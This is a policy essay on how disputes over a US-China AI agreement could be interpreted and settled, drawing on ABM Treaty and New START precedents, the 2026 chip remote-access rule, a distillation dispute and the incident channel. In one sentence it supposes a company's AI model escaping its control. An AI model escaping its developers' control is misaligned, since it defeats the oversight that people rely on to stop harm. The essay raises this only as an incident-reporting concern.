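The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties tells interpreters to read a treaty's words in the light of its "object and purpose". This is sensible for most treaties but hard to apply to an incompletely theorized agreement, whose parties signed because they did not have to agree on its purpose.

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans roller skates or toy cars. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a military truck that local people wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but most people would still want to know whether the ban was meant to keep the park quiet, safe or free of ugly objects.

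The ABM Treaty had a similar problem with the word "currently". It banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. In October 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers and other weapons for use in space, announced a broad reading under which the ban on development and testing applied only to the kinds of technology in use in 1972. Under the older, narrow reading, those technologies were only examples, and the ban covered new ones too.

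Choosing between these readings required a view of what the treaty was for. If its purpose was to stop a race between missiles and defences, a laser in space threatened that purpose as much as an interceptor rocket did. But Reagan hoped that defences would one day make nuclear missiles useless, so he and his critics were arguing about whether missile defence was good.

The Standing Consultative Commission did not settle this either. The dispute was resolved mainly in Congress, where Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record, rejected the broad reading in 1987, and helped pass laws that denied money for tests the narrow reading forbade. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The treaty held because Congress restrained the president, and China has no legislature that could restrain Xi in this way.

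The understanding on military AI could raise the same difficulty sooner. The Straits Times reported that Bessent described it in two ways in one interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approves an operation and an AI system then picks every target, only the second version is satisfied.

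The choice between the two versions would have to depend on the purpose of the understanding. A human decision at the start may be enough to avoid an accidental war, but preventing machines from killing people by mistake requires someone to review the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must keep, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Preventing that reliance would be a third purpose, and it would require rules about how long an officer has to think.

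In the invented training run, too, what should count depends on the cap's purpose. If the cap is meant to slow the growth of AI's abilities, the 3 × 10²³ operations spent on attempts should count, because they make the model better. If it is mainly meant to let each side check the other, perhaps they should not count, because inspectors can hardly tell them from ordinary use.

Still, parties can often settle a particular dispute without agreeing on the principle behind it. Washington shrank its silo shelters without accepting a general rule about what the other side was entitled to see by satellite. The judges Sunstein describes do something similar when they decide a case on narrow grounds. This works when the side that gives way loses little. It is much harder when the answer will govern an entire programme, as it did with Reagan's space weapons and would with a rule about how developers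 may train models.

### Chips, copying and access in 2026

The American chip rule of 16 November took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

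At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so the threshold is low enough to matter for the kind of training cap that some researchers want in a treaty. The rule also shows how lawyers would argue over such a cap. It counts together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in each of three Malaysian data centres, it is under the limit if the centres are separate and at twice the limit if they are linked. The law firm Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider sending the government comments on how the rule combines facilities, and advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as one. It also calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres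 contestable.

China's objection was much broader. The foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" that went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

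Neither government's published text on AI from September mentions chips. But the leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which Beijing can read as a promise not to impose new restrictions and Washington can read as a polite introduction to a list of specific deals. So a trade dispute has become a dispute about what the presidents agreed, and they have no body that could settle it.

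A second dispute concerns distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The first disagreement is about what happened, and Anthropic holds most of the records. The next would be about what a compute cap covers. Distillation can give the student some of the teacher's abilities for much less compute, so negotiators would have to decide whether the teacher's training counts towards the student's total. The accusations also make incident reporting harder, because a Chinese company whose model had escaped its control might hesitate to share logs or outputs that showed where the model had learned its skills.

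In 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreigners, and in June of that year foreign users briefly lost access to the company's models. Such restrictions affect America's friends more than China, which Anthropic does not serve, but they set a bad precedent for any agreement that depends on foreign testers. If a treaty gave foreign testers access to a model and an American official blocked that access on security grounds, the two governments would argue over whether the treaty or the official decides.

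### Could the incident channel survive this?

A dispute over chips could disrupt the US-China dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the dialogue is part of the trade talks, and Bessent's department wrote the chip rule. A Chinese official could easily show anger over chips by cancelling a meeting with him about AI. In September, according to Xinhua, Guo Jiakun called exchanges on AI integral to a constructive relationship between the two countries. That gives Beijing a reason to continue the exchanges while relations are good, but also an excuse to stop them if relations worsen.

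The channel is also unfinished. As of 17 November, nobody had publicly said who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials can quietly abandon a channel without staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought distrust could slow even limited exchanges of technical information.

Yet neither Chinese ministry threatened the AI dialogue when it condemned the chip rule. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked for a return to consultation, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later, according to The Straits Times, Xi told Trump that disagreements the two countries could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively". The Chinese readout also promised more cooperation on AI. The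 governments had not announced a date for the next AI session by 17 November but later set it for the 27th, so the rule did not stop them from scheduling it.

Trade talks also continued, and officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm products (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). These talks are only limited evidence about AI commitments. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said agriculture was relatively easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Soybean sales benefit both countries quickly, whereas the benefit of sending an incident warning is mostly that it may prevent harm.

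The incident channel will probably remain formally in place through the chip dispute, judging by how similar arrangements between Washington and Moscow have fared. The two governments agreed to add fax machines to their hotline in July 1984, when relations were dreadful, and Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START. Such arrangements are easy to maintain and give neither side an advantage, so cancelling one is a poor way to punish a rival. It is much less certain that officials in Beijing would use the channel during the dispute, because China has refused to take American calls in the past.

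More friction was already likely because China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was to expire on 27 November, the day of the AI session, and the trade truce was to expire on 10 January.

### What the cases say about remedies

A technical annex can prevent many arguments about meaning. One sentence saying that attempts count as training would have prevented the dispute about the invented run. But an annex cannot make a government want the treaty. Between 1993 and 1997, American and Russian officials on the Standing Consultative Commission worked out which short-range missile defences the ABM Treaty allowed. They accepted systems with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres a second, provided nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. The limits were clear, but many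 senators wanted the defences that the treaty forbade. Clinton never submitted the agreement to the Senate, and it never took effect.

A standing commission is worth having, mainly for small disputes. Past commissions settled the dispute over silo shelters but not those over the radar, the 9M729 missile or the New START inspections. Each commission needed both sides' agreement to act, and Russia stopped one by not attending. An AI agreement could require a meeting within seven days of a request and count a refusal to attend as a breach. It could also give the commission a small technical panel, with experts from both countries and a chair from a third, to answer factual questions such as how many operations a run used. The panel would not decide whether the run broke the treaty. The United States turned against the Appellate Body largely because it thought the body was making law, so a panel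 that cannot interpret the treaty has a better chance of lasting.

Scheduled reviews suit disputes about fairness, because a government that dislikes a rule knows when it can next ask for a change. The ABM Treaty had a review every five years. At the 1988 review, the United States mostly denounced the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the two sides issued no joint statement. Five years would be far too long for AI. A yearly review could deal with new training methods, though it would also give a dissatisfied government a chance to threaten to leave each year.

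Suspending obligations in proportion to a breach has a better record than withdrawing completely. The Vienna Convention allows a party to suspend a treaty wholly or in part after a material breach. When Russia withheld data under New START, the United States withheld similar data but kept to the warhead limit, the treaty's central rule, which stayed in place for three more years. In an AI agreement, Washington might hold back its next test report if Beijing's were late, while both continued to send incident warnings. However, the accuser decides whether a breach has occurred, and could invent one to escape a duty. Requiring a commission meeting first would make this a little harder. If the accusation were of secret training during a pause, the commission would have to meet within days, because the honest side may have only months to respond.

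Expiry dates allow an unhappy government to wait instead of breaking its word. New START's expiry in 2026 may have made it easier for Russia to promise to observe the limit, though nobody can prove this. Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last months preparing to race. Lobbyists can also time their campaigns to the date. Yet a treaty with no end date or exit clause can lead to a dispute like North Korea's. The Vienna Convention lets a party leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change, but only in narrow circumstances, and a government could claim that almost any powerful new model was such a change. Finke finds such cases hard to predict, but suggests that one is likely to arise if a country outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

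Keeping an AI agreement separate from trade would help protect it from trade disputes, the most active kind now. The governments could move the AI dialogue out of the trade talks, give it its own officials and calendar, and put the incident channel in a separate text, as Washington and Moscow did with launch notices in 1988. But separation offers only partial protection, since the war in Ukraine damaged New START even though it was a separate treaty. Separation could also mean losing the attention that Bessent and He Lifeng give AI as part of the trade talks, and weakening the link to trade penalties, which are among the few strong enough to deter a serious breach. The incident channel needs no such penalty and would gain the most from separation, but a pause might have to stay connected to trade.
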